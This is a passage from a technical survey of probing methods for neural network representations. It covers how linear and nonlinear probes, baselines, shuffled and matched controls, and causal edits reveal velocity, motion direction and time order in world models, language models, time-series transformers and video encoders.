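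Zhang and colleagues suspect random torques in their own Reacher model. Such torques would make the arm behave more like the case in the last column of the noise table, so a wider window would help little. Random torques can't explain the TwoRoom result, since TwoRoom has no torques.

For rotating joints, the linearity of the probe may be a sufficient explanation. Suppose an encoding contains an angle θ as cos θ and sin θ, without any noise. When the joint turns by a small angle ω, sin θ changes by about ω cos θ. This is positive on one side of the circle and negative on the other for the same rotation. If all angles are equally common and unrelated to ω, these cancel on average, and a linear probe scores zero however many frames it reads. A multilayer probe could instead approximate

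sin θ_t cos θ_{t−1} − cos θ_t sin θ_{t−1} = sin(θ_t − θ_{t−1}),

which determines any rotation of less than 90 degrees. The products in this formula combine entries from different steps, which is what a linear probe can't do. But this argument doesn't extend to the agent in TwoRoom, whose position a linear probe can read directly.

The ridge regression penalty might affect all seven rows. If it explains why these probes missed the part of velocity that position predicts, it could also have hidden a weak motion signal. No single property of the data explains the results on every task, so the near-zero scores are better evidence about this probe than about what three LeWM encodings contain together.

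### An explicit motion code compared with a plain window

Zhang and colleagues found that linear probes on windows of frame encodings can work well in their small models of a coasting ball, a pendulum and a cart with a pole. The table gives correlations with true velocity, as ranges where they report ranges. The first three score columns are for the model with a recurrent predictor, whose encoder still receives one frame at a time.

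| Task | One encoding | Two encodings | Three encodings | TI-JEPA motion code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting ball | −0.037 | 0.72–0.81 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.571 |
| Pendulum | −0.008 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.879 |
| Cart and pole | +0.037 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.302 |

The network that produces TI-JEPA's motion code has no constant terms, so three identical frames always give a code of zero. A probe on this code reads one vector, but that vector is computed from three frames.

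Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the motion code keeps velocity in a separate place where it can be read. This is convenient, but the plain three-frame window gave a higher correlation in all three tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the encodings came from different models and the window contained 24 numbers while the motion code had four. Still, a linear probe could find velocity in these small models without a special motion code.

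With a vision transformer, the motion code's much higher correlation on the cart-and-pole task appeared again in a second training run, at 0.911. For the pendulum, the two runs gave correlations of 0.832 and 0.819. On Reacher, a linear probe failed on both the motion code and a window of three baseline encodings, even though the R² for position was between 0.68 and 0.94.

A linear probe can work even when the encoding is curved, as it does on the pendulum. If an angle stays within a limited range, its sine tracks it closely enough for subtraction across time steps to work. Curvature and random torques both remain plausible causes of the failure on Reacher.

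### Nonlinear probes on newly trained models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) obtained much better velocity scores in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They trained three world models, LeWM, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and Reacher. Some versions learned from images and others from the simulator's true state. DreamerV3 is recurrent, and the standard TD-MPC2 encoder receives three frames together.

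A separate probe with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units was trained for each physical quantity and tested on held-out episodes. The probe read one vector for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and three consecutive encodings joined into one input for LeWM trained on images. The score is the probe's average absolute error divided by that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, so 0% is perfect and 100% is as bad as the control.

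Velocity errors were between 3% and 22%, while position errors were mostly between 0% and 7%. For the cart and pole, the velocity errors depended on the input.

| Input to the world model | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Images, standard context | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Images, one frame of context | Not tested | 130.6% | 130.4% |
| Images, standard context, plus true velocity | 8.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
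| Images, one frame of context, plus true velocity | Not tested | 1.8% | 1.3% |

DreamerV3's encoder receives one image at a time, so its recurrent state must carry information about motion from earlier steps. The probe needed only one vector from that state. Zhang and colleagues had not probed their own model's recurrent vector, a gap this result partly fills.

With only one frame of context, the errors for TD-MPC2 and LeWM rose to about 130%. This fits the proof that a sharp still frame contains no information about velocity beyond what position reveals. An uninformative probe should score about 100%, so the extra 30 points may come from fitting noise in the training episodes. Supplying the true velocity cut the error to less than 2%, which confirms that the probe could read velocity when the vectors contained it.

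For LeWM, it is less clear what the one-frame test changed, because in the standard version the probe itself joined three separate encodings. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider don't state whether the probe still read three encodings when the model had one frame of context. If it read only one, the error of 130% is what the proof predicts. If it still read three, one-frame training must have made the encodings much less useful for comparing positions, which would be more surprising.

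The gap between this study's results and those of the tests on the released LeWM models is larger than it looks, because the results are in different units. If errors and velocities have distributions of the same shape, an error of 22% corresponds to an R² of about 0.95, and 10% to about 0.99. Zhang and colleagues found R² values just below zero.

But the studies differ in their probes, models, tasks and test data, all of which could affect the score. Zhang and colleagues used linear probes on released models, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used nonlinear probes on models they had trained themselves. The studies share only one task, Reacher. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also collected their test data with bursts of strong random actions, to cover a wide range of positions and velocities. Faster movement makes the difference between frames easier to detect above the decoding error.

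The most closely matched results come from the probes that read three LeWM encodings, but even these differ in the probe, the training data and the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also fitted linear probes, but these read a single vector. Their comparison of linear and nonlinear probes on LeWM therefore also changed the number of frames, so it doesn't establish which of the two mattered. Fitting linear and nonlinear probes to the same three encodings from the released models would separate the effect of linearity from that of the encoder and its training data.

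## Telling information found from information computed by the probe

When a probe reads two frame encodings and outputs a ball's velocity, it may have computed the velocity itself by subtracting one position from the other. If the encoder reads one sharp frame at a time, the probe must have done this, except for whatever it can predict about velocity from position alone. With contextual hidden states, the probe's output would be the same whether one of the vectors contained the velocity or all of them contained only positions.

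The same doubt applies to probes on a single vector. Suppose attention has copied the previous position into the current vector, so that h_t contains both q_t and q_{t−1}. A linear probe can weight them +1 and −1 and output the velocity, even if the model never computed the difference itself.

In its strongest form, the objection covers every quantity that depends on the input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, no two texts give the same matrix of last-layer vectors at all positions. A probe of unlimited complexity could therefore reconstruct the text from this matrix and compute anything that follows from it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) applies the idea to a map from a whole prompt to one vector. If that map never gives two prompts the same vector, even the filler vectors in the fifty-digit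 example differ slightly with the digits.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found such traces. Merin made ten copies of an arithmetic question that differed only in the last digit of one number, then tried to read that digit from the vector at the last prompt token. A probe given the difference between each copy's vector and the average of the ten was right 79% to 88% of the time on average in three language models, and at least 92% in a fourth. Chance was 10%. An ordinary probe, given one prompt's vector at a time, was right only 12% to 27% of the time, and training on 45,000 questions raised this to 52% at most. Even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a trace. A probe that recovers the sum of two numbers may therefore be computing it from traces of the numbers.

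### What a limited probe can extract

One reply is to limit the probe and ask how much it can extract within that limit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones, where each probe f turns an input x into a probability distribution f[x] over the values of Y. The uncertainty that remains about Y after the best probe in V has read X is

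H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[X](Y)].

The *usable information* is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best guess that ignores X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a suitable fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y, so the R² of a linear probe already measures it.

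When a network processes its input, it can increase usable information but never mutual information, by the data processing inequality. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a simple text classifier can use only the decrypted version. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly warns that, for probes, a highly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

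Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this distinction in *Conditional probing* to answer Pimentel and colleagues, who had concluded that probing isn't meaningful because, by the data processing inequality, a sentence contains at least as much information as any vector computed from it. Hewitt and colleagues accept the inequality but reply that probes shouldn't be estimating mutual information. A network contributes by making a property easier to extract.

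For velocity, this reply only partly resolves the doubt. Subtraction is linear, so a linear probe can compute velocity itself from the positions in different frames. A researcher can choose a family of probes that can't do this subtraction, such as probes that average the vectors in a window before reading them. If such a probe recovers a ball's direction, and the direction can't be inferred from the ball's position, the individual vectors must contain some information about motion. Otherwise, the researcher needs to know how well the same probe would do without the network.

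### Subtracting a baseline or conditioning on it

The usual comparison subtracts the score of a probe on a baseline B, such as the word embeddings, from the score of a probe on the network's vectors H. Hewitt and colleagues call this *baselined probing*. It can mislead when B and H contain different parts of the answer.

Suppose a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, which account for 70% and 30% of its variance. The baseline contains only the larger part, and the network's vector contains only the smaller one. The linear R² is 0.7 for the baseline and 0.3 for the vector, so the baselined score is −0.4, although the vector supplies everything the baseline lacks. *Conditional probing* gives the probe both and subtracts the baseline's score alone:

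Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where the zeros stand in for the missing vector. In the example this is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The choice between baselined and conditional scores can change conclusions about layers. In ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers, Hewitt and colleagues found that the baselined score for parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Much of the apparent loss was information that the word embeddings already contained. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information that was absent from the embeddings also lasted into much deeper layers than the baselined scores suggested.

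Shen and colleagues handle correlated features by reversing the probe. Their *encoding probe* predicts the network's vector from a list of known features, and they measure how much worse the prediction gets when they remove one. For a moving ball, the features could be position and velocity. If removing velocity makes the vector harder to predict, the vector varies with velocity in a way that position doesn't explain. As they acknowledge, this result is correlational and doesn't establish what the model does with the feature.

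### Two gains and six outcomes

Let S(·) be the held-out score of the best probe in a fixed family, let H be the window h_{t−k+1}, …, h_t, and let X be the raw inputs. Two differences separate the contributions of the earlier steps and of the network:

- The *gain from earlier steps* is S(H) − S(h_t). It is a conditional score in which the current vector is the baseline.
- The *gain over raw inputs* is S(H) − S(X), or S([X; H]) − S(X) in the conditional version.

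X should include everything the model received, which may be more than the last k steps. If the model has read 100 frames and the raw-input probe gets only three, a probe on the model's activations may score higher only because the activations contain information from earlier frames. Embeddings can replace the raw inputs when the inputs are tokens.

In the table, "high" means clearly above the controls, and all three probes belong to the same family.

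| Single step | Window | Raw inputs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | One vector contains the quantity in a readable form, and the network did the work of making it readable |
| High | High | High | One vector contains the quantity or its ingredients, but the probe could have computed it from the inputs |
| Low | High | Low | The network made something easier to read, and the probe may have combined it across steps |
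| Low | High | High | The vectors preserve ingredients that were already readable in the inputs |
| Low | Low | High | The network lost the quantity or encoded it in a form this family can't read |
| Low | Low | Low | Nothing follows about presence, since another family might succeed |

In Brodjian and colleagues' tests, standard Othello matches the first row, and the variant with standard placement and no flips matches the second. There is therefore reason to credit the network rather than the probe only for standard Othello.

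The third row may also occur because a single earlier vector contains the whole answer, for instance if the model computed it at an equals sign several tokens back. To check, one can run a single-step probe at every position in the window. If the best of these matches the window probe's score, the window probe didn't need to combine information across positions.

For a moving ball, the window score and the raw-pixel score are unlikely to both be high, because a linear probe reads position poorly from pixels. An encoder that makes position readable will therefore produce a large gain over raw inputs even if it computes no velocity. The coasting-ball encodings of Zhang and colleagues are an example. A linear probe could read velocity from two or three of them but not from one, because the encoder had contributed only the positions.

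### The parity of three bits

A model reads one random bit per step, and the target is the parity of the last three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones. The parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of any one bit, so it is uncorrelated with each bit, and a linear probe on all three bits has R² = 0.

A probe with a small hidden layer can count the ones, n = b₁ + b₂ + b₃, and then compute

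ReLU(n) − 2 ReLU(n − 1) + 2 ReLU(n − 2),

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Input to the probe | R², linear | R², multilayer |
|---|---|---|
| Three raw bits | 0 | 1 |
| Three vectors, each containing only its own bit | 0 | 1 |
| One vector containing the parity | 1 | 1 |

The multilayer probe succeeds on all three inputs, so only the linear probe distinguishes a model that computed the parity from one that computed nothing. But someone who ran the linear probe alone could wrongly conclude from its failure on the three vectors that the model no longer contained the bits. Fitting both probes shows that the information is present but that the model hasn't yet put it in a linear form.

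### Fifteen properties of a time series

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* applies this reasoning to trained forecasting models. It defines 15 properties of a token, such as whether its values rise, how much they vary and how they compare with those of neighbouring tokens. In PatchTST, a token covers 16 points, and its initial embedding is a linear map of them. A linear probe can therefore read the direction of the trend, which depends on the last value minus the first, from that embedding. The probe's accuracy was 94.9% to 99.9% across eight datasets.

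Computing the three other properties, which are variance, the average squared step between neighbouring points, and how evenly the signal's power is spread over frequencies, requires squaring or similar nonlinear operations. Each label was the quartile of the property's value, so chance was 25%. Linear probes on the embedding scored between 27.7% and 54.9%. The study then measured how much each component of the first layer raised the score.

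| Model | Gain after attention | Gain after MLP |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | +6.4 points | +20.4 points |
| PatchTST retrained without attention | 0 | +28.8 points |
| PatchTST with one point per token | +10.9 points | +2.3 points |
| iTransformer, one token per whole series | +13.8 points | +5.5 points |

The pattern is consistent with what MLPs and attention can compute. An MLP can compute the variance of the 16 points in a token, but when a token holds only one point, attention must first bring in others.

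The same experiment would have given very different results with a multilayer probe. On the four datasets where the study tried one, it scored 91% to 99% at the embedding, and its score changed by at most 1.4 points after either component. The probe could recover the 16 points and calculate the variance itself, as in the parity example. The linear probe is also a reasonable choice here because PatchTST makes its forecast with a linear map, so a linear probe measures what information that map could use.

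The study pools the tokens from all input windows and splits them at random into training and test sets for the probes. Successive windows start one step apart, and a window that starts eight steps after another contains many of the same 16-point stretches, so near-copies of test tokens appear in training. This weakness probably matters little for the linear probe, which in the wider PatchTST models has 516 weights for about 168,000 training tokens. The multilayer probe, with about 17,000 weights, could benefit more from the near-copies.

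### When raw inputs win

*What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026) compares probes on Toto with models that read Toto's raw input. Toto is a transformer that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as disk usage and response times. Linear probes on its vectors predicted four labels for each series. The scores are macro-F1, the average across classes of a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is a perfect score.

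| Label | Probe on Toto | Best model on raw inputs | Toto with random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval, short or medium | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
| Domain, such as database | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of parallel series | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

All four scores from Toto are well above those for random weights and shuffled labels. Once the raw-input models are considered, only the first two scores are evidence that Toto's training produced useful information about the label. For domain, a model based on decision trees did equally well without Toto, and for the number of series, Toto's vectors did much worse than its raw inputs. Without the raw-input models, one would have concluded that training had produced useful information about all four labels.

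The raw-input models, however, are nonlinear, unlike the probe. Mavani and colleagues also trained them from scratch on 500 series in each split, while Toto had already been trained on a large collection. Toto's lead on the sampling interval therefore means that its vectors make the label easier to learn from 500 examples, but the raw window may still contain all the information. The neural models had an unfair advantage on the last label because the layout of their input revealed the number of series. A linear probe on six summary statistics, without that clue, still scored 0.635.

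### Controls and the explanations they test

Probing an *untrained network* with the same architecture shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the inputs. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave language models time series as digits and plots, then trained linear probes on the final token's vector. The average F1 was 0.611 to 0.672 for three trained models and 0.583 for one with random weights, compared with 0.195 for always guessing the most common class. Training therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success. When the input was digits alone, the untrained model scored 0.572, higher than trained Llama's 0.547. Schumacher and colleagues tested only one set of random weights, so small differences from it are uncertain. Mavani and colleagues used a stricter control, running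 Toto's trained layers in the wrong order. The score for the sampling interval was then 0.567, close to the score with random weights, so the trained weights helped only when the layers were in their original order.

*Shuffled order* can mean shuffling the frames before the model reads them or shuffling the model's vectors afterwards. Shuffling the frames, as in the tests on video models, changes what the model computes. Shuffling the vectors leaves each one intact and removes only the order in which the probe receives them. If a window probe retrained on the shuffled vectors keeps its score, it didn't need the supplied order. Retraining matters because a probe that has learned to subtract the first vector from the last will fail on shuffled vectors whatever they contain. Transformer vectors usually encode their own positions, so a nonlinear probe might still recover the order.

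*Shuffled labels* give the chance level. Shuffling them only within each position keeps any link between label and position, so the resulting score measures how much detecting positions helps on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* combines this within-position shuffle with an *origin control*, which gives every vector from the same position one fixed random label. A probe can solve the control task only by working out which position a vector came from, so its score there measures how well it can detect positions.

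A *position-only predictor* tests the same explanation by removing the content. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) masks every brain recording in the series given to a model, which leaves the model only the position of each trial, and subtracts the resulting gain from the total. Before counting a near-zero gain as evidence that position doesn't help, the study checks that the masked predictions still vary with position. The model was never trained on fully masked input, so it might give the same output everywhere, which would also score zero.

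*Matched capacity* keeps the window probe's size from affecting the comparison. For a window of ten vectors, a suitable control keeps the current vector and replaces the nine earlier ones with vectors from an unrelated episode. This probe has the same number of weights and receives the same kind of input, but the replacement vectors contain nothing about the current episode. Any drop below the single-step score measures how much fitting noise lowers performance.

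Comparisons between models also need to match the models' memory. Zhang and colleagues at first found no advantage for TI-JEPA over a predictor with three frames of history, because the history supplied the motion information that TI-JEPA's motion code was meant to add. They called this a false negative and switched to a baseline with one frame. The new comparison shows that access to motion helps, but it no longer tests the equally fair question of whether a separate motion code helps a model that already has the frame history.

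### Neighbouring frames in training and test data

Zhang and colleagues got a spurious R² of about 0.86 because they split the data by frame. At 50 frames per second, a ball hardly moves between frames, so a test frame is nearly identical to a training frame with almost the same velocity. Even a linear probe can exploit this if its input has enough entries to distinguish the training episodes.

The probe can score highly by recognising the scene and copying the velocity from a neighbouring frame, without extracting anything about motion from the frame itself. If the velocities in neighbouring frames have correlation ρ and the same variance, copying gives R² = 2ρ − 1. A correlation of 0.93 is enough for an R² of 0.86, and smooth motion easily exceeds that correlation.

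The usual shuffled-label control doesn't catch this error. Shuffling gives neighbouring frames unrelated labels, so memorising a near-identical frame no longer helps. The control then falls to chance, which makes the leaked score look better. The random labels in the time-series study have the same problem. A more sensitive control swaps whole sequences of labels between episodes and keeps their order. Neighbouring frames still have similar labels, but the labels are unrelated to the frames, so a high score shows memorisation.

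Even a split by whole episode can leak information if several episodes start from the same layout or come from the same recording. Mavani and colleagues kept each series entirely within the training, validation or test set, but they couldn't rule out that some of the series were in Toto's original training data, a problem that splitting the probe's data can't fix.

### Copies, mixtures and computed values

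Even with clean splits, a probe can read a computed value from a vector that contains only copies of the inputs. Merin's test for this considers a vector of the form f(a) + g(b), where a and b are two digits in the question. A linear probe on such a vector can do no better than a linear probe on one-hot encodings of the digits, whose score Merin calls the *copy ceiling*. If a linear probe for (a + b) mod 5 exceeds this ceiling, the network must have combined the digits in some way other than adding separate copies of them.

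Velocity can never pass this test with a linear probe that predicts a number, because q_t − q_{t−1} is a sum of one function of each position. The probe can get a perfect score from copies of the two positions alone.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the network computed the sum, because a random nonlinear mixture of a and b makes many combinations readable at once. Merin therefore compared pairs of problems that were identical except for a plus or minus sign. If a + b stands out on the plus problems and a − b on the minus problems, the vector depends on the operation. A first version compared probe accuracies. It failed in a case where the model was about to write the result, because even random functions of the two digits were readable with 99% to 100% accuracy, so the right one couldn't stand out. Comparing how much of the vector's variance each combination explained worked better,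 although in small transformers this also detected values that the model had computed but didn't use.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe score cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds, however good the probe's controls are. If we change the later layers of any trained network so that they ignore the direction a probe reads at layer 10, the vectors at layer 10 stay the same. Every probe on them therefore gets the same score, even though the network no longer uses the information.

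Merin edited vectors in Qwen2.5-7B to test whether the model uses the information a probe can read. The prompts ask for the capital of the country where a given city is located, and the model never writes the country's name. Merin replaced the part of the vector that encodes the country with the same part from a prompt about another city. At one position, this changed the answer to the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did. At the last token, a probe could read the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing even the whole vector there had no effect, so the model was not using the information at that position.

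An edit can also change the answer by altering information other than what it targeted. In problems with an intermediate result, changing the directions that encoded the result altered the final answer in 28% to 35% of cases. This fell to between 1% and 3% once Merin excluded the directions that encoded a copied digit, so most of the effect had come from changing the copied digit.

Edits that have no effect are harder to interpret. The model may keep another copy of the information at an earlier position, or attention may have read the vector before the edit, a possibility that also complicated the bracket experiments. The probe's directions may differ from those the later layers read. The test may also be too weak. One version of Merin's edit detected the use of an intermediate value in only three of five small transformers that certainly used one.

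Replacing the whole vector helps to separate these explanations. If that changes the output and the smaller edit doesn't, the position matters and the edit may have missed the relevant directions. If replacing the whole vector has no effect, the model isn't relying on that vector alone, but it could still use a copy elsewhere. Merin addressed this possibility in two-step arithmetic problems by replacing the vectors at every layer for five successive positions, covering the whole stretch between the intermediate equation and the token before the answer. This changed the answer to match a different intermediate result in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, whereas replacing the vectors at one of the original numbers did so in 88% to 90%. A standard probe had read the intermediate result at the last token of the prompt with up to 58% accuracy.

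Mavani and colleagues report a less conclusive null result. They fitted a linear probe to predict how bursty the next stretch of a series would be, then blended Toto's final-layer vectors for quiet series with those for bursty ones. In most cases, the probe's output rose more than it did when the quiet series were blended with randomly chosen ones, but Toto's forecasts became burstier in fewer than half. The change in the probe's output follows from the arithmetic of a linear probe, so it isn't evidence about Toto. The random series also differed from the bursty ones in ways other than burstiness, which could have hidden an effect. Toto may not use this information when it forecasts, or it may use it in a form that blending whole vectors doesn't isolate.

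## Motion and time order in video encoders

A single vector from a video encoder can contain information about motion, even before a probe combines several vectors. The encoder divides a clip into small blocks, and attention mixes information between them across space and time. A vector from one corner of the frame can therefore contain the direction of a ball that never went there. But a motion probe can also succeed by using the ball's position when position predicts direction, so the choice of videos matters as much as the choice of probe.

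### How motion enters a patch vector

V-JEPA 2 is a transformer from Meta that learns by predicting its own representations of hidden parts of a video. In the version whose attention Joseph and colleagues analysed, the input is 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels:

1. The encoder cuts the clip into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and two frames. This gives 8 time steps with 196 blocks each, or 1,568 in total.
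2. A learned linear map turns each block into a vector. The block covers two frames, so even this first vector can contain a difference between them.
3. At each layer, every block attends to every other block, including later ones. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which lets attention take account of the distance between blocks.

Suppose a bright ball moves from one block to the block on its right. Brightness changes by −1 in the left block and +1 in the right block. If the ball moves the other way, the signs swap. In both cases, the average change is 0 and the average *size* of the change is the same. The size can reveal that something moved, and roughly how fast, but not which way.

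Suppose attention gives each block information about the brightness change in the block to its right, and an MLP outputs 1 wherever brightness fell in a block and rose in the one to its right. This output appears when the ball moves right but not when it moves left, so its average over all blocks differs between the two directions. Averaging removes the arrangement of the vectors but keeps the information about direction that individual vectors already contain.

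Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, apply the same reasoning to playing a clip backwards. If an encoder processes each frame separately, reversal only reorders its vectors, and their average stays the same. They tested this on 1,200 clips of people handling objects. They averaged each clip's vectors, found the average difference between clips and their reversals, and used that direction to classify unseen clips as forward or reversed. Accuracy was exactly 50.0% with SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures to captions. It was 63.7% with the smaller of two V-JEPA 2.1 encoders and 74.3% with the larger, so their averaged vectors still contained some information about order.

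### Speed first, direction later

Joseph and colleagues studied three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels. They simulated a ball rolling in a straight line, filmed from above at 24 frames per second. The 392 videos covered eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, and seven starting positions for each combination. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the average of all block vectors. They also trained attention probes that kept the blocks separate.

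Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through each network. In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 Large, this happened between layers 7 and 8. This order fits the two-block example, where finding speed requires only the size of a local change, while finding direction requires comparing different places.

In early layers, probes on individual blocks detected only weak direction signals that were specific to one part of the screen. After the transition, many blocks contained enough information on their own to decode direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half. The score from averaged vectors rose more gradually, because an average can combine many weak signals before any one block is reliable. Probes for individual objects in CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, improved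 at the same depth, but their R² stayed below 0.4.

Acceleration was also readable early. Joseph and colleagues conclude from this that the encoder doesn't derive acceleration from velocity, but their data can't establish that. Every ball in the 280 acceleration videos started from rest and accelerated at a constant rate, so its average speed was proportional to its acceleration. A probe could therefore read acceleration from speed alone. Varying the starting speed would separate speed from acceleration.

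### A random start is not enough

The ball started within the same 4-by-4-metre square for every direction and speed, so the first frame doesn't indicate its direction. Later frames do, because a ball far to the right has probably been moving right.

The size of this clue follows from the design. Horizontal starting positions have a variance of 1.33, and horizontal velocities have a variance of 10. After t seconds, a linear guess of horizontal velocity from horizontal position has

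R² = 10t² / (10t² + 1.33).

| Frame | Time | R² for horizontal velocity from position alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 s | 0 |
| Middle of the clip | 0.31 s | 0.42 |
| Last | 0.63 s | 0.75 |

An encoder could therefore process every frame separately and still let a probe estimate velocity well, but this doesn't explain the main result. A probe given every position the ball had occupied, but not their order, could identify the start of the path if only one end lay inside the starting square. If both ends lay inside it, the two directions would be equally likely. By the same arithmetic, about 37% of clips are ambiguous in this way, which limits such a probe to an R² of about 0.63 for direction. The probe on averaged V-JEPA 2 vectors reached 0.97, so the encoder had supplied information about order. The moderate scores in earlier layers are less conclusive, because the ball's positions could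 account for some of them.

### A ring of directions

At the end of the transition, most units in the MLP layers responded to direction in a regular way. Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit's activation with

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ,

where θ is the direction of motion. The fitted curve peaks at one preferred direction, and across units the preferred directions covered the whole circle. The arrangement was disorganised in the first layer, and there was no similar ring for speed.

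To count the dimensions involved, they trained a linear probe for sin θ and cos θ, removed the directions it used from the vectors, and trained another, repeating this until the probes failed. Motion direction needed about 40 to 50 features at the transition and up to 80 near the output. With a stricter stopping rule, the count was between 66 and 136 dimensions in the layers from the transition to just before the last few.

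The large counts show that a probe can read direction from the vectors in many different ways. They don't measure the fewest dimensions that can hold direction. Removing two dimensions is always enough to prevent a linear probe from reading it. Let c₁ be the vector of covariances between the entries of h and sin θ, and c₂ the same for cos θ. Removing the plane spanned by c₁ and c₂ leaves only components uncorrelated with both targets, so the best linear probe has R² = 0 on those data. Removing the probe's own weights is less thorough, because other correlated entries can still reveal the direction.

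Joseph and colleagues then changed the vectors so that their probes would output a chosen direction. Using 20 of the successive probes, they reduced the average error of a separately trained probe from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. With five probes or fewer, the error stayed above 50 degrees. The main text gives an error under 0.5 degrees, but apparently for the same probes that determined the edit. Both figures measure a probe's output, so they don't show that the encoder uses the direction information in later layers.

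### Physical possibility and local attention

The same encoders can help distinguish possible events from impossible ones. An impossible clip in the IntPhys videos might show an object vanishing, changing shape or reversing its path without a cause. Probe accuracy rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95% at the depth where direction became readable, then declined towards the output. Accuracy at detecting shuffled videos rose at a similar depth, but accuracy at counting objects and classifying images did not.

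In V-JEPA 2 Large, the directions used by the motion and possibility probes barely overlapped. In most layers, the motion directions captured 7% to 13% of the possibility directions, compared with 6% to 13% expected by chance. This suggests that the two readouts are separate. Joseph and colleagues also take it to rule out the encoder reusing its representation of motion to determine whether an event is possible. But an encoder could compare a ball's direction before and after an event, then store the result along a new axis perpendicular to the motion axis. The result would still depend on the ball's direction.

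Joseph and colleagues also prevented each block from attending to nearby blocks in the layers around the transition. The excluded range includes the block's own place or time, and a time step covers two frames. In the table, direction scores are R² values and the other scores are percentages.

| Attention blocked | Direction | Physical possibility | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
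| Within 7 blocks in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 steps in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 blocks in space or 1 step in time | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Within 13 blocks in space or 6 steps in time | Below 0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |

Blocking only the nearest 3 blocks in space left the direction score at 0.95, and blocking only the nearest step in time left it at 0.94. Blocking both reduced it to 0.14, so nearby places and nearby times seem able to substitute for each other. Image classification hardly changed except in the most severe version of the intervention, where it fell sharply, so the intervention hadn't simply damaged everything.

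Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and physical possibility depend on a shared mechanism, but the table only partly supports this. Blocking three steps in time reduced possibility judgements to chance but left direction at 0.83, while the milder combined version nearly eliminated direction and left possibility above chance. Both depend on local attention, but seemingly in different ways.

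### Telling forwards from backwards

A clip and its reversal contain the same frames, so only frame order distinguishes them. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, trained attention probes on about 169,000 short clips, half of them played backwards. They tested the probes on videos of events that don't naturally run in reverse, for which people identified the playback direction correctly 89.2% of the time.

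| Encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained on images | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder | 50.7% |
| V-JEPA Large | 85.0% |
| V-JEPA Huge | 88.8% |
| InternVideo2, before training with language | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after training with language | 49.5% |

The result for DINOv2 follows from the probe's design. DINOv2 encodes each frame separately, and this attention probe has no information about position. The probe therefore gives a clip and its reversal the same answer and gets exactly one of them right. The score doesn't show whether a probe given the frame order could have done better.

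In both versions of InternVideo2, accuracy started near chance and rose from about the fifth layer. The version without language training approached human accuracy by the fifteenth layer and stayed high. In the version trained to match videos to captions, accuracy fell after the twenty-fifth layer and ended near chance. Captions seldom need to mention that a clip runs forwards, so this training may do little to keep that information easy to read from the encoder.

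The last layer may still have held the information despite its low score. When Han and colleagues trained language models on vectors from the caption-trained encoder, the best one reached 82.6%. If those vectors came from the last layer, the attention probe had missed information there.

They also varied how they compressed the vectors before passing them to the language model. With InternVideo2 before language training and 256 vectors per clip, keeping all 16 time steps gave 92.0% accuracy, while pooling them into 4 steps and keeping more spatial detail gave 78.8%. With 1,024 vectors, the scores were 95.1% and 91.8%, respectively. A Q-Former, which uses a fixed set of learned queries to compress the clip, left accuracy near chance at both sizes. An encoder's vectors can therefore contain order information that the compression step does not pass on.

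### When an image encoder scores 97%

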